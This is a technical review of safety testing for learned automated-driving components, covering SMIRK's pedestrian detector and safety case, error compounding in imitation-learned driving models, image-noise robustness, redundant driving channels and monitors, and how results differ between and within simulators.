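Within 80 metres, the people the detector itself missed were mostly only partly in the picture. Borg and colleagues call a person occluded when the box around them touches the edge of the image. The detector found 84% of occluded people, and rejection lowered that to 78%. The detector missed 165 of them, the same as its total number of misses within 50 metres, so those were probably the same images. Rejection added only 61 misses among occluded people, so some 2,700 of the misses it added were people in full view.

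The camera's limited field of view caused the original misses, although more partly visible pedestrians in the training data might help. The test does not show how SMIRK would respond to a child half hidden behind a parked car, because its simulated world has no parked cars.

SMIRK recognised only 76% of children beyond 80 metres. Its camera has a focal length equivalent to about 900 pixels, so a child 1.10 metres tall is only about 12 pixels high at 80 metres. Borg and colleagues attribute the poor recognition to this lack of pixels, and their results support that explanation. The training data also contained no children, but the detector still found 99.4% of children within 80 metres. If their unfamiliar proportions were the main problem, it should have missed many at shorter distances too.

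That 99.4% is far better than the published detectors' results on real street images, where they missed 44% of children even though every figure was at least 50 pixels tall. SMIRK probably did better mostly because a small figure on an empty road between green fields is much easier to find than one among parked cars, shop fronts and other people.

The autoencoder, by contrast, had trouble at close range, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. The developers attribute this to the training images, most of which show people further away. They compared the results with the nearest 10, 20 or 30 metres left out, and decided to switch the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres. Leaving out 30 metres separated people from cylinders much better, but it would have removed the protection against false braking over a longer stretch of road. It might also have greatly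 reduced how often the autoencoder rejected the construction worker, although the published figures do not break down his missed detections by distance finely enough to tell.

### Cylinders and identical radar echoes

A detector has to learn both what a pedestrian looks like and what isn't one. Real street images provide examples of non-pedestrians without extra labelling, because the detector learns to ignore the posts, bins, trees and road signs that are not labelled as pedestrians.

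A simulated scene contains only what someone puts in it. In SMIRK's images, the clouds move and everything else stays the same. A detector trained only on people in this landscape could score well by reporting anything that stands out from the road and fields, without learning much about what people look like.

The developers found that the detector needed images of cylinders to distinguish people from the other shapes. Only 0.23% of the training and tuning images contain a cylinder, so a few examples made a large difference. But the detector did not learn enough from them, as later tests with cones and pyramids showed.

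The autoencoder rejected all the grey shapes, which is a limited achievement. On a real country road, the difficult objects would be ones that look more like a person than a pyramid does, such as a scarecrow, a post with a jacket over it or a deer seen from the front. Borg and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave open how developers should specify negative examples for simulated data.

The simulator's radar is also simplified. Every pedestrian returns the same standard echo for a human body, and every shape returns the echo of a simple sphere. The strength of a real echo depends on the person's size, posture and direction. A child usually reflects less than an adult, so the radar may detect the child later.

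SMIRK does not look for pedestrians until the radar has found something. If all pedestrians have the same echo, the tests cannot show whether the radar detects some kinds of people too late.

The developers' method of measuring delays would also hide the problem. They measured the time from when the radar first put the collision less than 4 seconds away to when SMIRK began to brake, and it was zero in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. If the radar had detected a child two seconds late, the measurement would have started two seconds late too, and the result would still have been zero. The developers say that more realistic echoes could have changed their system test results.

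### Two collisions that simple braking does not explain

In two of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car hit the pedestrian although SMIRK had detected the person in the first possible image. In one, the car was travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and the pedestrian was running towards it from 20 metres away. A collision was unavoidable, but braking should have made it much milder.

SMIRK always brakes with full force, and on dry asphalt a car can then slow down by about 8 m/s². The pedestrian runs at 3 m/s, so the two meet when

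(16 + 3)*t* − ½ × 8 × *t*² = 20.

The solution is *t* = 1.57 seconds, when the car has slowed to 16 − 8 × 1.57, or about 3.4 m/s. The reported impact speed is 15.99 m/s.

Borg and colleagues say only that the pedestrian started 20 metres away and that SMIRK braked but "barely reduces the speed". The short distance explains the collision, but not why the car hardly slowed down. Gentler braking at 6 m/s² would still have reduced the speed to 8 m/s.

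Slow software does not explain the collision either. The detector never took longer than 52 milliseconds in these tests, and even if the brakes had come on 0.15 seconds late, the impact speed would have been only about 6 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed, so it must have gone without effective braking for more than a second.

The simulated brakes might respond that slowly, but no single delay explains both collisions. In the other collision, the car was travelling at 11 m/s, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the impact speed was 3.11 m/s. With full braking from the start, the car would have stopped in less than 8 metres without hitting anyone. With a delay of just over a second, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 9 m/s.

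The scenarios or the records may also contain an error. In about half of the pedestrian scenarios, the car's recorded starting speed is outside the range in the test plan. The plan for scenario 6, for example, calls for 15 to 20 m/s, but the recorded speed is 3.73 m/s. The developers have published the test scripts, so someone with access to the simulator could rerun the two collisions and see when the car begins to slow.

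Both scenarios counted as passed, because the test plan required only that SMIRK begin to brake. The top-level safety requirement likewise states only that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It sets no limit on the impact speed, so a system could meet it and still do almost nothing to protect the pedestrian. Under ISO 21448, this gap would be an insufficiency of specification.

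### A safety case for a simulated car

A safety case normally has to show that the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. For SMIRK, this is trivial, because the developers tested it in the simulator where it is meant to operate. Identical radar echoes and empty fields are shortcomings only if someone draws conclusions about real roads.

RISE does not draw those conclusions. It warns that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. It also limits the safety case to the learned component and assumes, without demonstrating it, that the development meets ISO 26262, the standard for faults. AI Sweden, the national AI centre that hosts the images, is less careful. On its page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, it calls the safety case and its 34 items "proof" that the learned component has achieved its safety goals. The construction worker's results make even the narrower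 claim about the simulator doubtful.

The safety case is better evidence about the method. It shows that a team outside York could apply AMLAS from start to finish, and how much work this takes even for one pedestrian on an empty road. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, and the work on data and deployment to change the most. They also recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators, because they had earlier found that similar scenarios can have very different results in different simulators.

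The developers inspected their requirements formally, kept the test figures separate and brought in a different team for the final test, but their safety case still does not address the rejected worker or the unexplained impact speed. This also shows a limit of AMLAS, which ensures that evidence exists and is linked to a claim, but still requires someone to notice an odd number in a table. Outsiders can do so here because the developers published results for each group, which carmakers rarely do. AI Sweden offers the images only to its partner organisations.

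### Later work with SMIRK's data

In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson presented the system as something other researchers could build on, and some of them have since criticised its data. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) judged that the images don't represent city junctions and crossings well enough, because no scene contains more than one pedestrian. They created MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences in which up to three people cross from either side or both sides at once.

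Gu and colleagues used these sequences as a reference for classifying crossings in real videos, not to retrain or test SMIRK, so it is still unknown whether SMIRK could handle a group. Its policy on rejected objects would need to change, since the developers justified it on the basis that only one object ever appears. With two people on the road, the software would have to track which one it had rejected. Otherwise, wrongly rejecting the first could stop the car from braking for the second.

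Gu and colleagues also cite an example from ISO 21448 about motion instead of appearance, in which a detection system might ignore a skateboarder because nobody in its training data moved that fast. SMIRK's figures move at up to 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h, and a skateboarder can easily go faster. A skateboarder at that speed would be outside SMIRK's design domain but could well turn up on a country road.

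To find such gaps, SMIRK's developers chose 25 pedestrian scenarios out of 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. A failure that requires three conditions together, such as a construction worker walking away from the car at medium distance, can still go undetected.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to search for failures in a different pedestrian-braking system. Their program generated scenarios from a list of permitted elements, such as the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, and used an evolutionary algorithm to explore the combinations. It found cases in which the car did not brake properly for children who looked small in the image, for people crossing from left to right, or in bad weather.

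Failures outside the intended conditions, such as extreme fog, led Bennaceur and colleagues to define the design domain more clearly. For failures within it, developers can change the data, the model or the requirements. The search covers only the listed ingredients, so it would find a problem with workwear only if someone had included it.

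## Learned driving models when the camera image gets worse

SMIRK learned to recognise pedestrians, but engineers wrote the rule for when it brakes. Other driving systems also learn to steer. If fog or noise spoils the image, such a system may take a slightly different path, which changes what its cameras record next.

### From images to a path

One example is openpilot, comma.ai's open-source level 2 system. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) describe its two neural networks in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*. The first reduces each camera image to a short numerical summary. The second takes the summaries from the last two seconds and outputs how sharply the car should turn and how much it should speed up or slow down. On the road, the model controls only the steering, while conventional cruise control sets the speed. The networks also mark lane lines, but only for display, and no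 written rule keeps the car between them.

The simplest way to train such a model is by imitation. Developers feed it images recorded while a person drove and adjust it until its output matches what the driver did.

A vision-language-action model is built on the kind of AI that answers questions about pictures. It outputs a path and a sentence that gives a reason for it, such as slowing down because the vehicle ahead is braking. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1 is one such model, with 10 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It uses several camera views and the car's recent motion to predict 64 points along the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds. In NVIDIA's noise tests, it needed 8 to 15 seconds per scene, which is far too slow to drive a car.

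### How small errors compound

People mostly drive near the middle of their lane, so recordings of human driving contain few images from a car drifting towards the kerb. If a model trained on these recordings makes a small steering error, the next image is a little less like the training images, which makes another error more likely.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

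*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*,

where *J*(*π*) is the total cost of the model's driving over *T* decisions and *J*(*π*\*) is the human's. Each decision costs between 0 and 1. The error rate *ε* is the probability that the model chooses differently from the human in situations that the human reached.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as 0.001 × 100², or 10. If errors didn't affect later decisions, it would be 0.001 × 100, or 0.1.

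*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an intuitive explanation of the square. The model can make its first error at any step, and in the worst case it fails at every remaining step. In the example, the chance of an error somewhere in the 100 steps is about 10%, and when one occurs, about half the steps remain on average. The expected cost is therefore about 4.9, which is about half the bound but 49 times the cost without compounding. At this error rate, the bound reaches the highest possible cost at 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, and is uninformative beyond that.

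Real driving usually goes better than the worst case, because a car that has drifted can steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if one mistake adds at most *u* to the later cost, the extra cost is at most *uTε*, provided that *ε* is measured in the situations the model itself reaches. If *u* is 5, the limit on the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.5. Their training method, DAgger, aims to keep *ε* small in those situations. The model drives, an expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the developers retrain it on the enlarged data set.

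The original bound counts each decision as right or wrong, but steering varies continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for such actions, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. Sufficiently varied expert data can prevent this.

### Good scores on recordings, poor driving

Goff and colleagues compared three versions of openpilot's model in a simulator. They trained one only on recordings of human driving and the other two on the model's own simulated driving.

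| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Average path error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Own driving, images shifted from real ones | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own driving, images from a generative model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The version with the lowest error on recordings failed most of the driving tests, so a developer who relied on that error to choose a model would have chosen the wrong one.

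*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in leading driving models. They scored close to human drivers on a standard test with recorded scenes but could not reliably make a simple turn in simulators. One of them, garage, rarely planned badly from positions that a human driver had reached. Inside junctions, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when garage itself was driving.

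The researchers also rotated each car by 4° as it entered a junction, on turns that three models otherwise completed. Rotating the car in the more harmful direction made the models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. An uncorrected 4° error moves a car 0.7 metres sideways over 10 metres. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect.

The models mostly corrected small errors on the approach to the junction, and most models could follow a straight road. Their errors grew inside the junction, so the danger depends on where an error occurs as well as on its size.

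Gao and colleagues then retrained 5% of openpilot's parameters, partly on its own driving. It went from completing 19% of turns in one simulator to 76%, while the recorded human drives passed every turn there. Alpamayo 1.5, from the same family as the model in NVIDIA's noise tests, completed 66% of turns in that simulator but only 28% in another. Researchers have also run lane-keeping models in several simulators to check for such differences. All these failures happened without added fog or noise.

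### Adding noise to the images

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both NVIDIA employees, tested how degraded images affect Alpamayo R1. They ran the model on a clean version and eight degraded versions of 1,996 recorded clips of real driving. Two of the degraded versions were darker or brighter, two had artificial fog, and four had random noise added to every pixel. The noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

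The average distance between the predicted points and the path the car had really taken was 2.00 metres with clean images, 2.16 metres at noise level 50 and 2.30 metres at level 70.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, analysed the same runs by scenario. They set each scenario's limit at the highest noise level that kept the average error within 15% of its value without noise. For all clips together, the limit was a noise level of 50.

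| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval for the limit | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Junctions | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

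The last column covers only runs in which the degraded image changed the model's written explanation, about a third of the total. Priyadershi and Frtunikj sorted these runs into six bands by how far the path moved from the one predicted with a clean image. The severe share is the proportion in the top two bands, which have average deviations of 76 and 124 metres.

Those distances are larger than the deviation at a typical point, because the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points. A value of 76 metres corresponds to about 9.5 metres at a typical point. *Lost in Fog* describes a deviation of 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but 5 metres on this measure is only about 0.6 metres per point. The strongest noise pushed 71% of paths past 5 metres on this measure.

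### Why one noise limit misleads

A single limit of 50 would be too strict for four of the scenarios and possibly too lax for nudging around an obstacle, although seven clips are too few to tell. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that how precisely the car has to steer matters more than how complicated the scene is. Noise in the picture may obscure the exact edge of a lane but still leave a traffic light easy to see.

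The limit also does not indicate how severe a failure will be. The model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping in lane, but the share of failures that were severe was four times as high. A small error in lane keeping shifts the path slightly, whereas at a red light the model may switch from stopping to driving on. A car that continues at 36 km/h instead of braking at 3 m/s² is 47 metres further along after 6.4 seconds.

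The evidence that scenarios differ in severity is stronger than the evidence that they differ in noise limit. About 71 of 602 changed runs at stop signals were severe, compared with 13 of 450 in lane keeping, while the intervals for the noise limits all overlap. Even the overall limit depends on a very small difference, because the average error at noise level 70 among the clips with a classified scenario was 2.214 metres, just above the permitted 2.209.

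The 15% rule also allows larger increases in error in scenarios where the model is already inaccurate. At stop signals the error on clean images was 2.47 metres, so the rule allows another 0.37 metres. For following a vehicle it allows only 0.26 metres. The largest increases under any of the eight conditions were almost equal, at 0.36 metres for stop signals and 0.34 metres for following a vehicle, but only the stop-signal increase is within its allowance. The higher limit for stop signals may therefore result from the model's poorer performance there. A fixed allowance in metres, based on the space available on the road, would avoid this problem.

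### How closely noise resembles fog and dirt

Random noise imitates the grain of a picture taken in poor light. It changes each pixel independently, so averaging over 100 pixels reduces it tenfold. Fog has much the same effect on neighbouring pixels, so averaging does not remove it. Mud on a lens hides the same part of the picture in frame after frame. The amount of random noise a model can handle is therefore a poor guide to how much fog or dirt it can handle.

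The artificial fog test is more relevant. Priyadershi and Frtunikj used a physical model of scattered light with two settings, meant to represent visibility of about 500 and 100 metres. The denser fog increased the average error by only 0.09 metres, but it moved 47% of paths past the 5-metre mark. They did not test dirt. They simulated glare by multiplying the brightness by 1.6, which, unlike real glare, preserves contrast until pixels reach their maximum.

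The car did not follow the predicted path in any of these tests, so each run shows the first error caused by a bad image but not whether the next prediction would correct it or make it worse. An extra 0.09 metres could be harmless on a straight road but matter at a junction.

### A second driving channel

If a learned model has weaknesses that its developers cannot find in advance, a car could carry a second, different system and switch to it when the first fails. Engineers call each complete system, from sensors to planned path, a channel. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) examined this idea at the chipmaker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*.

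Fu and colleagues first looked at why automated test cars hand control back to a human, which is called a disengagement. Companies testing such cars in California report disengagements to the state, and Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 of these reports from 2021. They counted a fault only if the report clearly named one, such as a software or hardware failure, and excluded cases in which the system had correctly handed over without danger. Functional insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), a related project, attributes 69% of disengagements to functional insufficiencies and 14% to faults.

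The ratio is approximate because companies describe events in different levels of detail, and an outsider can mistake a programming error that makes a car overlook a cyclist for an insufficiency. The test cars in these reports are also more automated than cars with ordinary driver assistance, and most disengagements are not crashes. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that adding a duplicate computer, which protects against broken parts, would leave most of these problems unsolved.

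Fu and colleagues then ran three systems, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated traffic. They found 42 errors, such as missed objects and wrong predictions. Apollo was the most capable, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier, which supports the idea that a weaker system can sometimes compensate for a stronger one's errors.

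In these runs, a script drove the car, and the three systems processed the scene one after another. No switching took place. Fu and colleagues proposed a design for switching, called Daruma, but did not test it.

### Switching in simulation

Hanselaar and colleagues did simulate the switch. Their design checks each channel's planned path against every channel's picture of the surroundings, which makes four checks for two channels and nine for three. If a check predicts a collision, the software calculates how long the car can wait before it has to make an emergency manoeuvre. The software switches to a safer channel only when that time has nearly run out, so the first channel has time to correct itself.

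In one example, the preferred channel placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel placed the same pedestrian at the edge of the road and about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the car was still using the preferred channel. At 1.5 seconds it switched to the second channel and continued safely.

The researchers inserted errors deliberately and counted the runs that ended in a collision.

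| Inserted error | One channel | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first channel misses an object | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The first two channels miss the same object | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The first two make the same wrong prediction | 78% | 72% | 0% |

A second channel doesn't help if it misses the same object as the first. In this experiment, the third channel prevented every collision because the researchers left it unaffected and all channels had accurate information apart from the inserted errors. Real channels may fail together much more often. Suppose each of two channels misses a pedestrian in 1% of approaches. If the misses are independent, both channels fail in one approach out of 10,000. If half of each channel's misses come from fog that makes both miss the pedestrian, they fail together about 50 times as often.

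### Which channel is right?

When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. A majority vote can also be wrong. In an example from Fu and colleagues, two of three channels plan to drive on and only the third plans to stop for a child.

The design by Hanselaar and colleagues avoids the question by treating a predicted collision as real if it persists until little time is left. This protects against missed objects but causes some unnecessary reactions. In their tests with a non-existent pedestrian in the lane, a simpler design that could only make an emergency stop braked at 8 m/s². Theirs decelerated at only 0.2 m/s² because its other channel could steer around the supposed pedestrian or carry on.

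Another approach is to monitor whether a model is working in conditions it can handle. Alpamayo's explanations might help. In *Lost in Fog*, the path moved 5.3 times as far, on average, when the degraded image changed the explanation as when it did not. Treating such a change as an alarm caught 65% of deviations above 5 metres and gave false alarms in 10% of the other runs. But the test compared each explanation with one from a clean image of the same scene, which a car in fog does not have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose comparing explanations from successive frames instead, but have not yet tested this. The wording of an explanation alone gives no warning, because the model produced equally confident descriptions of a clear lane ahead when the image was bad.

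In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) built two monitors and tested them in a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. The first compares a camera-based detector with one based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It considers only objects within a zone around the car, which depends on speed, steering and braking distance. When the car approached a box with a picture of a car on it, the camera model detected a truck and the lidar model detected no vehicle. The monitor triggered an emergency stop without determining which was right. Stopping is reasonable in a car park but can itself be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway.

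Like SMIRK's autoencoder, the second monitor detects scenes unlike the training data, but it triggers braking instead of preventing it. The car stopped for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data, and recorded the scene. After being retrained with that recording, the detector recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. A fair test of what the detector had learned would use other people in other positions.

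Aslam and colleagues staged one scene for each monitor and did not measure false alarm rates. They plan for the car to switch to simpler software that sorts lidar measurements by shape, but have not tested the switch. That software detects pedestrians as cylinders and vehicles as rectangles, so it might well have trouble recognizing a person lying on the road.

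## One pedestrian-warning system tested in two simulators

Alpamayo 1.5 completed far more turns in one simulator than in another, so a test result can depend on the simulator as well as on the driving system. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by running PeVi, an industrial pedestrian-warning system much simpler than Alpamayo 1.5, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In PreScan, they found 229 dangerous scenarios in which PeVi missed the pedestrian. Only 78 of these had the same result in Pro-SiVIC, the simulator in which RISE later built SMIRK.

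### Searching for dangerous scenarios

PeVi warns the driver but does not brake. It monitors a rectangle on the road ahead, called the acute warning area, whose size depends on the car's speed and the shape of the road. A sensor provides each object's position, speed and time to collision. If an object is in the rectangle or within 20 centimetres of it, and the time to collision is short enough, the software checks that part of the camera image for a pedestrian.

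The simulated road was straight and empty except for one pedestrian crossing from the right. Five numbers defined each scenario: the car's speed (up to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting position. Testing 20 values for each number would mean 3.2 million combinations, which would take about six years to run at one minute each.

Search-based testing runs a few scenarios instead of all of them, measures how dangerous each one was, and uses the most dangerous to create the next few. Borg and colleagues set the search to minimize three measures: the shortest distance between the car and the pedestrian, the shortest distance between the warning area and the pedestrian, and the shortest time to collision.

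The search algorithm, NSGA-II, checks whether one scenario dominates another, meaning that it is at least as low on every measure and lower on at least one. This avoids adding the three measures together, which would require deciding how many metres are worth a second. If the car comes within 0.5 metres of the pedestrian in one scenario and 2 metres in another, the first dominates as long as it is no worse on the other two measures. If the second has a shorter time to collision, neither dominates and both can survive. The algorithm combines the numbers that define the surviving scenarios, shifts some of them at random and runs the new scenarios. Each search kept ten scenarios at a time and lasted 150 minutes. The 40 searches in each simulator produced 400 final scenarios.

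All 800 scenarios were critical, meaning that the car hit the pedestrian, came within 1 metre or had a time to collision of half a second or less. Borg and colleagues called a critical scenario a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

| | PreScan | Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scenarios | 400 | 400 |
| Collisions | 396 | 345 |
| Safety violations | 229 | 236 |
| Pedestrian detected | 171 | 164 |

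The simulated car kept going whether or not PeVi gave a warning, so a detection did not prevent a collision. The standard is lenient, since a detection a tenth of a second before impact would count as a success.

These totals are almost the same, but different conditions explain the failures in each simulator. The researchers trained decision trees, which split scenarios by simple conditions, to find out when PeVi missed the pedestrian. In PreScan, the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h in 181 of the 229 violations. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations depended on the pedestrian's direction and a walking speed of at least 1.17 m/s. An engineer with only PreScan would probably investigate the car's speed first, while one with only Pro-SiVIC would probably start with the pedestrian's direction. The only clear condition shared by the trees and test results from both simulators was a car speed of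 72 km/h or more, at which PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario.

### The same scenarios in the other simulator

Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's 400 scenarios in the other one.

| Result in the original simulator, then in the other | PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC to PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, then missed again | 78 | 212 |
| Missed, then detected | 45 | 0 |
| Missed, then no longer critical | 106 | 24 |
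| Detected, then detected again | 114 | 64 |
| Detected, then missed | 38 | 0 |
| Detected, then no longer critical | 19 | 100 |

Only 34.1% of the violations from PreScan remained violations in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 89.8% in the other direction. Much of this difference comes from scenarios that stopped being critical in the other simulator, rather than from Pro-SiVIC finding more reliable failures. Their numbers were almost identical in both directions (125 and 124), but most of those from PreScan had been violations, whereas most of those from Pro-SiVIC had been detections. These scenarios provide little evidence of PeVi's ability to detect a pedestrian in danger, because the danger did not arise.

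Among the scenarios that remained critical, PeVi's detection result was the same in both simulators for 192 of the 275 from PreScan (70%) and all 276 from Pro-SiVIC. The simulators' results therefore differed only for scenarios from PreScan, and by less than the headline figures suggest.

Scenarios naturally become somewhat less dangerous in the other simulator, because the search selects those that turned out worst in the first. A collision requires the car and the pedestrian to reach the same place at the same moment. A pedestrian running at 3 m/s crosses the path of a car 1.8 metres wide in 0.6 seconds. If the pedestrian sets off half a second later in the other simulator, most such collisions become misses.

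Neither direction shows which simulator is closer to reality, because the study included no physical car.

### Motion, sensors and lost messages

Borg and colleagues used the same unmodified version of PeVi and the same search settings in both simulators. They also removed the buildings and the pedestrian's shadow from the PreScan scene to make the scenes easier to match, but several differences remained.

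| Possible cause | Difference between the simulators | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A man swinging his arms in PreScan, a woman pumping hers like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC, in different clothes | Left the difference in place |
| Background | A visible horizon in PreScan, mountains and a dirt verge in Pro-SiVIC | Simplified the scenes but could not match them fully |
| Sensor models | Different built-in camera optics, resolution and radar echoes | Matched the settings as far as possible |
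| Message timing | PeVi and PreScan work in step, while Pro-SiVIC sends a message every 40 milliseconds without waiting | Left the difference in place |
| Lost messages | About 20% of messages from Pro-SiVIC did not reach PeVi | Ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result |

Messages went missing because the software running PeVi could not keep up with Pro-SiVIC. One lost message lengthens the interval between messages from 40 to 80 milliseconds, and a car at 72 km/h covers 1.6 metres in 80 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that the losses did not affect the results, because neighbouring messages were nearly identical. That is plausible for random losses, but repeating the test 20 times would not remove a delay that occurred in every run.

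Differences in the time to collision are some reason to suspect the sensor models. When the researchers ran Pro-SiVIC's scenarios in PreScan, the time to collision changed by at most half a second in 156 of 400 cases, but by more than 3.5 seconds in 195. The distance between the pedestrian and the warning area changed by no more than 1 metre in 348 cases. However, PeVi uses a time to collision of 4 seconds if the sensor does not detect the pedestrian or if the pedestrian stays far away, so a large change can come from either the sensor or the motion.

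This rule also weakens the search. If the sensor never detects a pedestrian right in front of the car, the scenario gets the harmless-looking value of 4 seconds. The search can then keep it only because of the two distances, although a complete miss is what the testers want to find. Borg and colleagues recommend measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models. They expect dropping the time to collision would make the results more consistent, but they did not test this.

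The testers could not determine how much each cause contributed. They could test this by recording the paths of the car and pedestrian in one simulator and replaying them exactly in the other. If PeVi still gave different results, motion could not be the reason. They could then use the same human figure in both simulators, and after that the same message timing.

### Different results from the same simulator

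A difference between two simulators is hard to interpret if repeating a test in the same simulator can also change the result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined five test set-ups in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They call a test "hard flaky" if it passes in some runs and fails in others with nothing changed. Between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky, depending on the set-up and what the researchers measured. In one example, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another. Both runs looked realistic, so discarding strange-looking runs would not have solved the problem.

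In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found that 43.6% of 220 benchmark scenarios in CARLA gave inconsistent results. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. Their earlier workshop paper, *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), reported a share of over 31%. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were inconsistent, but the researchers tested a different and much simpler driving system there.

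A likely cause in CARLA is the game engine that calculates its physics and images. The engine does many calculations in parallel to save time, and they can finish in a different order each time. A tiny difference in the car's position can then grow, as small steering errors do in learned driving models. Testers can fix the random generator's starting number to control deliberate randomness, such as the behaviour of other drivers, but this does not control the order of parallel calculations.

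If a scenario leads to a crash in 30% of runs, two runs in the same simulator will have different outcomes 42% of the time. Comparing one run from each of two simulators could therefore easily suggest a difference between the simulators that does not exist. A single run without a crash is also weak evidence of safety. If each run has a 10% chance of a crash, five runs will include at least one crash only 41% of the time.

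### Digital siblings

Testers can guard against misleading results from one simulator by using several and prioritizing the failures that the simulators have in common. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call simulators used this way digital siblings. They tested three lane-keeping networks, which steer from camera images, in BeamNG and another simulator, Udacity.

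Their method first searches each simulator separately for roads on which the car leaves its lane. It then runs the roads from each simulator in the other and groups similar roads by their number of turns and the sharpness of their tightest bend. For each group, it multiplies the two failure rates:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂.

If the car fails on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined score is 40%. If it never fails in one simulator, the score is zero, however often it fails in the other.

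Biagiola and colleagues compared these scores with results from a digital twin, a simulator built to match one particular vehicle, here a 1:16 scale electric car. They made six comparisons, with each network trained on two kinds of images. In four, the siblings predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone. On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG. The combined score was zero, which matched the twin, where the car did not fail.

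The method did not always help. In one comparison, the siblings' scores correlated at 0.450 with the twin's failure rates, lower than either simulator alone (0.469 and 0.521). The stronger argument for using siblings is that a developer without a digital twin does not know which simulator is worse, and combining two limits the harm from choosing the worse one.

### MultiSim and simulator-agnostic failures

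Digital siblings combine the results only after both searches finish, so either search can spend hours on failures that occur in just one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, which runs every road in both simulators during the search.

The search gives each road four scores. The first two are how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each simulator, the third is the difference between those distances, and the fourth is how much the road differs from earlier ones. The search favours unfamiliar roads on which the car strays far, and by similar amounts, in both simulators. It starts with 20 random roads, combines and alters the best ones, and replaces some of the weakest with new random roads. When time runs out, it reports the roads on which the car strayed more than 2.2 metres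 in both simulators.

The researchers used BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey in pairs, then reran a selection of the failing roads five times in the third simulator. They counted a failure as simulator-agnostic, meaning that it recurs in other simulators, only if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of the failures from MultiSim met this standard, compared with 65% of those from digital siblings and 47% of those from searches in one simulator.

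The comparison favours MultiSim because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while failures from a single-simulator search had to recur in two. If each failure had an independent 69% chance of recurring in each additional simulator, about 48% would recur in both. The extra check alone could therefore explain the gap between 70% and 47%.

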